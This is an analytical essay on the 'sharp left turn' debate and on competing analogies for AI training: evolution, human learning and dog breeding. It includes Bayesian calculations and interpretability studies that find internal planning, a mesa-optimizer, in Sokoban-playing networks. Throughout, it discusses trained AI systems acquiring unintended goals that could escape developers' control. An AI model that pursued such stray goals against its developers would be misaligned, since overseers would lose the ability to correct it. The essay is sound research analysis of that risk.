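Pope's explanation can still hold if it depends on how much knowledge a species passes on. Passing on a few tricks helps a species only a little, but its gains have no limit once it passes on enough to build further knowledge. Something must then have brought humans over that threshold. If that was a gain in general intelligence, the kind of cause Soares had in mind is part of the explanation.

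A commenter on another copy of the post thought that humans had made at least two jumps. Pope's account covers the first, the rise of behaviourally modern humans, but not the second, which came once enough of them were together. Another commenter, in the discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, added the scientific revolution as another jump, and suspected that above some level of understanding, everything already written becomes much more useful. An AI that reached this level could immediately draw on most of the internet, whereas early humans had to create their culture first.

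These objections only slightly weaken Pope's account of the speed of human progress. They are stronger against the claim that culture fully explains the jump, and his conclusion depends on that claim.

### Mowshowitz's response and Pope's answer

Pope's post won a first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to answer it. His *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to each item on the list. He argues that an inner optimizer only has to exist, whether or not it is obvious or anyone created it deliberately. He adds that it doesn't need billions of times more power if it is better at the things that matter, and that supervision can be too weak to control it.

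Pope replied that the list covers only jumps with the same cause as the human one. He had introduced it that way, so the objections don't apply to it, though they are a useful reminder that a jump could have another cause, as he had also said. He thinks progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects this to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study beforehand.

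Mowshowitz thinks these two routes closely resemble people working out how to teach their children. He also thinks an AI takeoff lasting a few years would be sharp enough, given that the information age before it lasted decades and the industrial age lasted centuries. Pope answers that a sharp left turn requires fast progress, a sudden gain in generality, and the failure of alignment methods that had been working.

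In the original post, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities. He expects most of the techniques to keep working, and predicts no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. Anyone can test this by choosing a pair at random. But the tests would use present systems, and Mowshowitz points out that the worry was always about more capable ones. He grants that good results would be some evidence.

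They also disagree about the separate training runs. Mowshowitz asks why it should reassure anyone that a system's goals depend on the details of its training, given that developers will keep training new systems on new data in new ways. The question baffles Pope, who cannot see where else a system's alignment would come from. Mowshowitz is right that this dependence is not reassuring in itself. But Pope did show that the human case is a poor example of one trained system behaving differently in new conditions, which is all he needed to show.

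Their most useful disagreement is about evidence. Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Anyone who learned of such a history would surely worry less about AI. Our actual history must therefore be a reason to worry more.

Pope calls the imagined world nearly impossible and restates the dispute in probabilities. Let G be the claim that general features of optimization processes produce sharp left turns, and let H be the fact that humans had one. Both sides can accept that P(H | G) is close to 1. In Pope's reading, Soares needs P(H | not G) to be close to 0, so that H is strong evidence for G. Pope puts this probability close to 1, because he argues that culture would have produced the human jump even if G were false. Like X in the calculation about dumb holes, G is a doubtful claim that would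 make the effect more likely in both source and target.

Suppose someone gives G a probability of 20% before considering human history, and sets P(H | G) at 1:

| P(H if G is false) | Likelihood ratio | New probability of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 21% |

The imagined history does not change this picture much. Mowshowitz's principle is correct, because if the absence of a jump would lower a probability, its presence must raise it. But the two changes can differ enormously in size. Suppose a sudden AI jump has a probability of 10%, that this would fall to 1% if humans had developed gradually, and that there was only a 1% chance of their doing so. The starting probability has to equal the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances:

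0.10 = 0.99 × (new probability) + 0.01 × 0.01.

The new probability is 10.1%. "No evidence" is therefore not literally true, but if culture made the human jump nearly certain, the evidence is too weak to matter. The doubts about culture make the middle row of the table easier to defend than the last one, though even the middle row gives only a modest update.

Pope also objects to judging an AI scenario by how closely it resembles human evolution. He recommends modelling the causes in each case separately, using the human outcome to revise the causes they share, and then seeing what the revised AI model predicts. For example, stronger optimization over more steps produces more progress in both cases, but the effects differ because the two processes have different structures. In human evolution, culture suddenly let about a billion times more optimization contribute to progress, so the shared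 cause predicts a leap. For AI, it predicts that larger training runs will keep producing better models.

### Byrnes's imagined designer

Steven Byrnes, the researcher who compared AI training with learning within a lifetime, first tried to meet Pope's three conditions by looking at the whole AI industry. In his comparison, each company's training run is an inner optimizer, and the outer optimizer is the competition in which successful methods attract imitators and funding. Pope did not expect any developer to suddenly have 100,000 or more times the computing power of all earlier ones. Byrnes answered that a better algorithm could make a training run qualitatively different without such a jump in computing power.

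His other suggestion, which proved more important, was in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and surpassed humans within days. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would also learn more mathematics without any new data. The language models of 2023 had no comparable ability to keep improving by themselves. Pope replied that a system can learn autonomously in this way only if it is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. Chess and mathematical proofs allow this because it is easy to check who won or whether a proof is valid. Pope later added that most important fields, such as engineering design and military strategy, don't allow it.

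In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes (2025) rebuilds the argument around autonomous learning. He agrees with Pope that natural selection differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, so he replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev, who is clever but not all-knowing. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev designs the human brain, hoping that people will have high genetic fitness. She gives it a powerful learning procedure and some innate drives, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, leaves, and returns in 2025.

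| Ev and humans (source) | Developers and AI (target) |
|---|---|
| Ev designs the learning procedure and the drives | developers write the training code and the rewards |
| each person learns during a lifetime | the AI learns during training |
| humanity runs unsupervised for 100,000 years | AIs work things out without people following the details |
| people want and do things that Ev did not foresee | *AIs may want and do things their developers did not foresee (inferred)* |

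Ev returns to find ice cream, video games and contraception. She would be pleased that people still eat when they are hungry and still have children, but much of what she finds would surprise her. While she was away, people generated ideas, kept the ones that worked and built on them, without anyone improving the human brain. The resulting inventions gave them choices that had not existed when Ev tested her design. Byrnes thinks their knowledge stayed accurate through these changes because experiments could correct it, while nothing similar kept their desires in line with Ev's.

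For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is when AI systems start this kind of open-ended learning. It need not happen overnight, and he expects it to take longer than a single training run. In early 2025 he thought it had not begun. Publicly available models had been improving quickly, but in his view only because people kept giving them more data, larger networks and better training methods.

This version relies on the fact that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains and no outside help. A learning system can therefore become far more capable without anyone redesigning it. Pope's main objection doesn't apply, because the argument doesn't depend on learning that went to waste. However, the conjecture is now less sharp, since a transition spread over years would give developers time to notice it.

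The story is weaker as evidence that alignment will fail. Ev was away for 100,000 years, but developers can watch a system at work, examine its internals and intervene. Byrnes accepts that this difference is important. Ev also never made fitness an explicit goal, whereas language models, as a commenter on the review pointed out, learn from detailed descriptions of what people want. Byrnes doubts that obedience learned this way would survive repeated changes in a system's ideas and options. He adds that nobody can settle this by observing models that have not gone through such changes.

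### Whether chains of reasoning restore the two levels

One of the first commenters on Soares's post wrote that any solution to alignment will rely on some difference between AI and human evolution. The human example therefore cannot show which proposals will fail until someone analyses the differences. The debate became more productive when people did this. Pope attributed the human jump to the loss of learning at death, which gave his critics a specific claim to dispute, and Byrnes attributed it to autonomous learning instead. Researchers can look for either cause in training methods that did not exist when Pope wrote.

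One such method became prominent in late 2024. Developers began to use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train language models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. A reader then asked Pope whether this had made evolution a decent analogy after all. The process now has two levels, since the model tries an approach, notices mistakes and builds on partial results within a chain, and training adjusts the network between batches of chains. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe getting better answers from longer reasoning as "essentially a meta reinforcement learning (RL) problem", meaning that the system learns how to learn during a task.

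Each chain also starts from scratch, as an animal does. *A lens on the sharp left turn* sums up Pope's view by comparing AI training to a single, continuous lifetime. That comparison fits training on a fixed body of text better than it fits this newer stage.

But the resemblance fails where it matters most to Pope's explanation. When a chain leads to a correct answer, training makes its steps more likely in future, so part of what the model worked out passes into the network, whereas natural selection cannot write what a bird learned into its genes. Training also scores the results of the chains instead of leaving them to run for a lifetime. The chains are short, too. Even if each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 10,000-token chain counted as an update, a human generation would contain over 100,000 times as many updates. If Pope is right about the cause of the human jump, chains of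 reasoning give little reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

In Byrnes's mechanism, a sudden jump depends on whether a system can keep what it discovers, discard what turns out to be wrong and build on the rest. In 2025 he doubted that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 would lead to one, because what they worked out accumulated only within one context window (the text a model can take in at once) or through training that remained partly tied to human knowledge. But he allowed that a change in training no bigger than the one that produced o1 might be enough. His doubt was about the models of that time. The question would have to be assessed again for a system that keeps its own notes from task to task or trains repeatedly on its own results.

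Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a system the same long series of problems, erasing one copy's notes after each problem and letting the other keep and revise them. If the second copy suddenly pulled far ahead in many fields at once, erasing the first copy's notes would have wasted a great deal of learning, contrary to what Pope expects. Steady gains, or gains only where answers are easy to check, would count against a sudden jump. To test the other half of the conjecture, researchers could check whether the copy that kept its notes still pursued the goals its developers had given it.

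## Choosing between rival comparisons

People compare AI training with human evolution, a child growing up, or dog breeding, and these comparisons suggest different conclusions. Someone defending a view can pick whichever comparison supports it, so a listener has to consider how the speaker chose the analogy as well as what it shows.

Suppose an advocate could find a supporting analogy with probability 0.95 if their claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a listener who gives the claim a 30% probability should raise it to 31% after hearing the analogy. A failed search would be more informative, with a ratio of 0.05/0.10, which would lower the 30% to 18%. But an advocate who finds no analogy will usually argue in some other way, and nobody hears about the failed search.

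The ratio is so low because the advocate has many sources to choose from. In another invented example, suppose each possible source has a 0.6 probability of supporting the claim if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the others. The advocate mentions a supporting source whenever there is one.

| Sources to choose from | Chance of finding support if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio |
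|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

A listener who saw all five sources in the third row would learn much more. If four supported the claim, the ratio would be about 9. If only one did, the ratio would be about 0.2, which is evidence against the claim, even though the advocate could present that one analogy in the same words.

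These figures count only the existence of an analogy as evidence. A listener can get further evidence by checking the analogy against the relevance checklist, but will still not know which sources the advocate passed over.

People can also select comparisons that suit them without meaning to. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that forecasters look for an analogy that supports their forecast and stop when they find one. Their example is an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. The officials who approved it relied on Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and looked no further, although Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

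### Chimpanzees, golden retrievers and aliens

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, accused people worried about AI risk of choosing their analogies selectively. He listed ten, including a superior alien species, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus. He thought such comparisons gave listeners a detailed but unjustified picture of future AI systems.

Barnett's main example came from an interview in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which could tear your face off as an adult no matter how charming it is or how well you raise it. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee comparison shows that misalignment is possible, but saw no reason to think it was a better guide to how likely misalignment is than a comparison with the dog.

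Barnett also thought people object to comparisons selectively. As he remembered it, he met far more resistance when he compared AIs with domesticated animals than when he compared them with aliens, at least on forums like LessWrong. He found this irrational, since nobody has any experience of aliens. One commenter defended the alien comparison because people who use it openly admit their ignorance, whereas comparing AIs with something familiar tends to make people overconfident. Barnett replied that "alien" often makes people think of something quite specific, such as Hollywood invaders bent on extermination.

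Steven Byrnes objected to ranking the things AIs are compared to. He thought readers should ask what point an analogy makes and whether that point is valid. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and Shakespeare compared someone to a summer's day, and Byrnes thought it would be silly to answer either by listing differences. He therefore refused to say whether AIs are more like aliens or more like today's language models overall. He also suspected that some of Barnett's critics disagreed with Barnett's point rather than with his use of animals as a comparison.

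Byrnes is right about how to judge a single argument, but his rule doesn't solve the selection problem. The chimpanzee comparison supports the valid point that a friendly young animal can become a dangerous adult. The golden retriever comparison supports the valid point that choosing which animals breed can produce a friendly species. Someone who hears many points like the first and none like the second will be misled, even if each point is valid.

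Another commenter suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival and explain why their own is better. Cotra's interviewer had raised a rival, the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett considered this a weak rival because the informed optimists he had in mind do not think of AI that way. Pairing analogies helps only if an opponent would choose the rival analogy.

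Some analogies are hard to compare with a rival because the speaker never states them. Barnett wrote that he expects AIs to be "born directly into our society" and to fill human-shaped roles in it. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objected that this makes readers think of children and then find the rest of the description reassuring for reasons it never gives. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument.

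### Disputes over reference classes

Barnett allowed one use of analogies as evidence, as members of a reference class. A forecaster takes a base rate from this group of past cases by counting how often something happened in it. He added that the forecaster must look for all the relevant cases, including the unwelcome ones.

Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how well this can work. Kahneman was on a team designing a curriculum for Israeli high schools that expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. He asked an experienced colleague to think of similar teams. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The project ended up taking eight years.

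That reference class was convincing because the team was clearly another curriculum team, and because the colleague remembered the failures too. AI training has no such obvious class. In the dispute over dogs, one commenter pointed out that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, which makes the golden retriever a more selective choice than the chimpanzee. Barnett replied that researchers do not generally breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, while gradient descent does select AI systems for it. Friendliness to humans is rare among all species but much more common among those that people have deliberately bred, although the commenter noted that domestication took a long time and remains incomplete. The base rate was supposed to help us avoid asking about mechanisms, but to choose between these two classes we have to ask which one shares a mechanism with AI training.

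Another commenter called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and proposed that the less controversial a reference class is, the better it is. By that standard, both sides in the dispute over dogs were still arguing by analogy. Someone else recommended making estimates from several classes, giving them different weights and seeing how much the answer changes. This shows how much depends on the choice of class, though it doesn't identify the right one.

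### Pope's case for human learning

In 2022, before his post on the sharp left turn, Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers were using the wrong source. They wanted to know how a system's values relate to the signal that shaped it, and they looked to evolution. He thought they should look at how individual people acquire values during their lives. A person is born with a learning process and with reward circuitry, the parts of the brain that make some experiences reinforce the behaviour that led to them. The person's values then develop from what happens to them. Pope gave five reasons for preferring this source:

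1. Gradient descent changes a network directly, as learning changes a brain, whereas evolution changes only the genes. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large neural network.
2. There are billions of people to learn from, but the human species evolved only once.
3. People differ in their reward circuitry, learning and surroundings, so they cover more of the range of possible learning processes than one evolutionary history does. (They still cover very little of it, as Pope accepts.)
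4. Researchers can observe people learning today and run experiments on them. They know little about which traits selection favoured in early humans, or how strongly.
5. Evolution had no chance of success. Selection needs differences to work on, and since no early human had the concept of genetic fitness, none valued it more than any other.

Having billions of people to study tells us more about human learning, but it doesn't tell us whether gradient descent resembles it. These people also aren't billions of independent cases, because they share nearly all of their genes and the same basic brain design. The argument for changing the source of the analogy depends mainly on the first reason and the fifth, which explains why evolution's failure was a special case.

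Pope also uses the idea of screening off. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the outcome. A recipe affects how a cake tastes only through what the baker does, so someone who knows exactly what the baker did learns nothing more about the taste by reading the recipe. In the same way, Pope says, a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings screen off evolution. If V is the person's values, L the learning process and reward circuitry, S the surroundings and E the evolutionary history, then:

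P(V | L, S, E) = P(V | L, S).

Evolution explains why children like sugar. But once we know how strongly a particular child's brain responds to sugar and what the child has eaten, evolution does not help us predict what the child will ask for at breakfast.

The equation is sound, but its implications are limited in two ways. Nobody knows L completely, so evolutionary history can still help us guess which experiences the brain rewards. The equation also covers only what happens after the reward circuitry is in place. AI developers have to choose the rewards, much as Byrnes's imaginary designer Ev chose the human drives, and their choice may not produce what they hope for. Human learning is good evidence about what a system does with the rewards it gets, but not about whether designers choose the right rewards.

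### What the weights mean

Pope estimated how much each kind of evidence should count in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training signal. He gave human learning about 60% of the weight and human evolution about 4%. The other 36% went to sources including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and results from machine learning. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply.

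The figures are weights on evidence, not probabilities that anything will happen. To see their effect, suppose someone thinks that human learning suggests a 30% chance of some bad outcome, evolution 90% and everything else 50%. The weighted average is:

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.396, or about 40%.

Swapping Pope's weights on human learning and evolution would raise the average to 73%. With his original weights, lowering evolution's figure from 90% to 10% would lower the average by only about three percentage points.

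One commenter took the 4% to be the share of human values that comes from evolution, and asked whether a snake with human-level intelligence, raised among people, would then be 96% aligned with humanity. Pope answered that it would probably learn very different values, because its brain would not reward the same things. The commenter thought this strengthened the objection, since an inherited difference had decided the outcome. The snake example shows that a good upbringing isn't enough if the rewards are wrong, and in AI the developers set the rewards. It doesn't affect the weights, which concern predictions about AI.

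Pope later added a note saying that he had learned more about deep learning theory and had shifted his weights "quite a lot" towards current results in machine learning. The 60% is therefore no longer his estimate, and he has moved some of that weight to evidence that does not depend on an analogy with humans.

### What human learning suggests

People's values tend to resemble what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving this person great power would change that. This is more reassuring than the usual analogy to evolution, though he accepts that it would not hold for everyone.

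But Pope doesn't claim that people are inner aligned. He imagines a button that would activate a person's reward circuitry as strongly as possible but would also kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it because of values they had already learned, and would get much less reward than they could have. This is the kind of stray goal that proponents of the evolution argument infer.

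Changing the source of the analogy makes little difference to whether we should expect trained systems to have goals other than their reward, because humans have such goals whichever comparison we use. It does change the kind of goal we should expect, since a person's goals stay close to what their experiences taught them. Developers might even prefer a system that refuses to press the reward button if the reward is only a rough stand-in for what they want.

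Some commenters were dissatisfied with the comparison. One asked what the objective of human learning is supposed to be. Another suggested that it is roughly to learn whatever contributed to fitness in the ancestral environment, such as cooperation and a taste for fatty food, and that people do well by this standard. A critic replied that this lowers the standard until it is easy to meet. The critic added that evolution had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one failure would be a global catastrophe, an advantage AI developers may not have.

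Rewards within a lifetime also do not easily explain some human values. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cares about what happens in the very distant future, and many people care about doing what is right even though philosophers cannot agree on what that is. One defender of the comparison with how rewards shape a brain answered that culture took thousands of years to produce such concerns, and that developers could train AIs to imitate the human thinking behind them. This may work, but that comparison no longer supports it because it relies on imitation.

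### Which process builds the mind

kman (2025), in *"DL training == human learning" is a bad analogy*, defends the older comparison. ("DL" is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.) People learn language and mathematics from far less data than language models need. Some human abilities, such as perfect pitch and picturing things in the mind, also seem to be innate. From this, kman concludes that evolution did most of the work of building human minds and that learning does very little of it. In deep learning, the training does most of the work and the code that programmers write beforehand does very little. Training should therefore stand beside evolution, as the process that builds the mind.

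Others go further and compare human learning instead with in-context learning, which is a model's use of information in the text it is currently working on, without any change to the network. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes this comparison and also compares gradient descent with evolution. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* does the same for ChatGPT. On this view, the earlier part of a conversation corresponds to the earlier part of a person's life, and the training data correspond to what happened to the person's ancestors.

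The best comparison depends on what we want to predict. Buckman's seems the natural one for predicting how quickly a finished model will pick up a new task. For predicting whether a model will develop unintended goals, how much of the mind a process built matters less than what information the process had and what it could change. Human learning is much closer to gradient descent than natural selection is in both respects, even if kman is right about which process built more of the mind. kman defends evolution only as an existence proof of inner misalignment, and accepts that it passes on far less information than training does.

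### Dogs as a source

A 2026 proposal uses selective breeding instead of natural selection as the analogy for AI training. Breeders decide which traits to favour and where their animals live, just as developers choose the rewards and the training text, whereas nobody decided what natural selection would favour in early humans.

Dogs are the proposal's main example because people bred them partly to get on with humans. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression.

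The proposal also explains how breeding differs from training. Breeders have to wait for useful variations to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every part of a network after each batch of examples. A dog's genome contains no concept of what humans want from a companion, whereas a language model can describe this in detail. Human learning is closer to gradient descent in both respects, but people cannot choose what their own brains reward, and brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating. Breeding and human learning therefore each share a feature with AI training that the other lacks.

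Dogs are weaker evidence about unfamiliar circumstances. Breeders choose them for how they behave in much the same homes and fields where their descendants will live, so a dog's friendliness is little evidence of what it would do with abilities no dog has had. The proposal itself includes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who love them more. Dogs were also picked as an example after their domestication had succeeded, and a fair reference class would include the animals that people tried and failed to tame.

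### Experiments on finding and using analogies

Psychologists have studied how people come to think of one analogy rather than another. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would have no effect. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

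Before seeing the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the results of this and later experiments. About 10% of participants solved the puzzle without any story, and about 30% solved it after reading about the general. When the experimenters then suggested using the story, roughly another 50% succeeded.

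Most people could therefore use the analogy but did not notice it, even though they had just read the story. A hint also helped in Bauernschmidt's replication, reported in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people notice analogies better if they first try a problem, fail and later come across the useful cue. But Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people spontaneously transfer solutions much less often between problems that come from different fields and look different.

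In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tried to separate what brings an earlier case to mind from what makes people judge it a sound match. They predicted that judgements of soundness would depend on shared relations, such as one event causing another. But in *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) write that surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings, usually seem to be what reminds people of a case, though people sometimes recall one because of its relations. Gentner (1987), in *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*, likewise held that surface similarity affects what people recall more than what they infer once they have an analogy.

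If this applies to AI, people may think first of the comparisons that look most like AI, and no one may think of one with the right mechanism. But these experiments do not show that a well-chosen analogy leads to true conclusions. The fortress story helped because the experimenters wrote it to fit the puzzle.

Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies improve forecasts. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes for each. In one, nurses threatened more strikes over pay. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's dam. Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted the similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10 and said which outcome it implied. The researchers took the outcome implied by the highest-rated analogy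 as that expert's forecast.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| Outcome of the highest-rated analogy | 46% |
| The same, if the expert had two or more analogies | 56% |
| The same, if the expert also had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Experts who thought of only one analogy did little better than those who were asked for analogies and could not think of any (38% were right, compared with 34%). Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

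The study was small, and the 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who could recall several similar conflicts may already have known more, in which case the result would partly reflect their knowledge rather than the benefit of listing analogies.

Other results are mixed. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to predict the effects of two government policies, such as how many students would use a laptop subsidy. A simpler version of the method, in which the experts recalled analogies but made the final forecasts themselves, improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. A group of five who discussed their analogies in person improved it by 54.4%, but there was only one such group, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit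 from collaboration. In his earlier thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green reports that 62% of forecasts were correct when people simulated the conflict by playing the parties, compared with 45% for structured analogies.

None of these percentages applies to AI. The forecasters were predicting what people would do, their analogies were mostly about people in similar disputes, and the researchers could check the answers. Nobody has direct experience of natural selection producing a mind, and there are no past superintelligent systems to compare with a future one. The more modest lesson, to list several analogies before settling on a forecast, is still reasonable because it also reduces the selection problem.

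### Combining several sources

Someone choosing between comparisons with AI training can proceed in four steps:

1. State the feature to infer, then list several sources before judging any of them. Include some that don't look like AI.
2. Include at least one source that points the other way, preferably one that an opponent would choose.
3. Rate each source by how likely it is to share the relevant mechanism with AI training. Keep the rating the same whichever way the source turns out.
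4. Combine the sources according to these ratings, and count sources that overlap only once.

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% credence that a future system will have a stray goal. The reader counts people who refuse to press Pope's button as having stray goals and, despite the doubts about dogs, counts dogs as lacking them. The values of r, the probability of a shared mechanism, are invented, and the likelihood ratios follow from the r model.

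| Source | Reason for the rating | Stray goal? | r | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | responds only to results, but acts through genes | yes | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Human learning | changes the brain directly, but nobody chooses its rewards | yes | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| Selective breeding | people choose what to favour, but it acts through genes | no | 0.15 | 0.74 |

Multiplying all three ratios gives about 1.5, which raises the probability to 60%. But the first two rows both describe humans, so the reader should not count them as independent. Using only human learning and dog breeding gives 58%. An advocate who mentioned only human learning would have led the reader to 65%, and one who mentioned only dog breeding would have led them to about 43%.

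Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, which were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the closest analogy alone. Combining sources may still make sense for AI, because their experts knew the conflicts well enough to say which was closest, while people who compare AI with evolution, children and dogs disagree about which is closest. But the result is a good reason to give poor matches very little weight. It is also better to write down the rule for combining sources beforehand, since experts who overrode their own analogies did badly.

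The reader can then check which rating matters most. If r for human learning were 0.05 instead of 0.30, the 58% would fall to 45%. Two people who reach these different answers disagree about how closely gradient descent resembles learning in a brain, and they can look for evidence on that without debating the dog comparison further.

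## Weighing an analogy against tests of AI systems

Someone who has to guess how many people will die in the next war, and knows nothing about it, could reasonably start from the average of past wars. To use the same average for a particular war that people already have direct information about would be absurd. The January 2026 post that attacks the evolution argument uses this example to show when a broad comparison stops being useful. In 2005, its author thinks, a comparison with evolution may have belonged in a best guess about AI, because there was little else to go on. Researchers can now observe how systems trained in a particular way behave in unfamiliar circumstances, and the author considers even poor evidence of this kind far better than the analogy. (The author admits that the war example is itself an analogy.)

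The author also gives an example of direct evidence overturning an analogy. In 2015 it seemed very likely that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have goals that people could easily observe, since in animals the two go together. Language models later held intelligent conversations with little or no sign of goals.

### What a test adds

The r model shows how much an analogy still matters after a test. Suppose a reader gives a system a 0.30 probability of having a stray goal, and an analogy with r = 0.1 raises this to 0.37. Researchers then test the system and get a result that is ten times as probable if the system has a stray goal as if it doesn't. The odds of a stray goal rise from 0.59 (0.37/0.63) to 5.9, which is a probability of 0.85. Without the analogy, the same result would raise the reader's probability from 0.30 to 0.81.

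| | Before the test | After a worrying result (ratio 10) | After a reassuring result (ratio 1/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analogy | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Weak analogy (r = 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Strong analogy (r = 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The first two readers reach similar estimates whichever way the test goes, so they have little reason to keep arguing about the analogy. The third reader still sees a one-in-five chance of a stray goal after a reassuring test. Direct evidence therefore outweighs an analogy only if the analogy was weak or the test was very informative. I think the evolution analogy is weak, because DNA and humans' lack of a concept of fitness could explain much of what happened to humans.

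The calculation also assumes that researchers tested the system the question is about. They can't yet test future systems, but they have tested both parts of the daemon argument on existing ones: that training can produce optimizers inside a network, and that trained systems can end up with goals nobody intended.

### Search inside game-playing networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the rules. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a box would later leave each square and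 in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, and their predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one.

A network might contain a readable plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues also built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added signals representing the long route to the network's activity. When the route was the player's own path, the network took the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. When the route was a box's path, the signals worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random signals of similar strength worked in at most 34%.

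Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design in more detail. They found 59 channels, or separate layers of its internal map of the board, that held the planned routes. When they erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they had trained independently.

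Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The network they studied builds routes, compares them and drops the bad ones, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by search. Its internal measure of a good route also differs a little from its reward. In training, the network loses 0.1 points for every step, but its route channels do not record a route's length. It usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one. They call the difference benign, and the network still solves puzzles.

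This is a better existence proof than the human brain, because gradient descent produced it without a genome. But it is much weaker evidence of how common such systems are, because Sokoban rewards planning heavily and the network's design lets it repeat its computation several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a second game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

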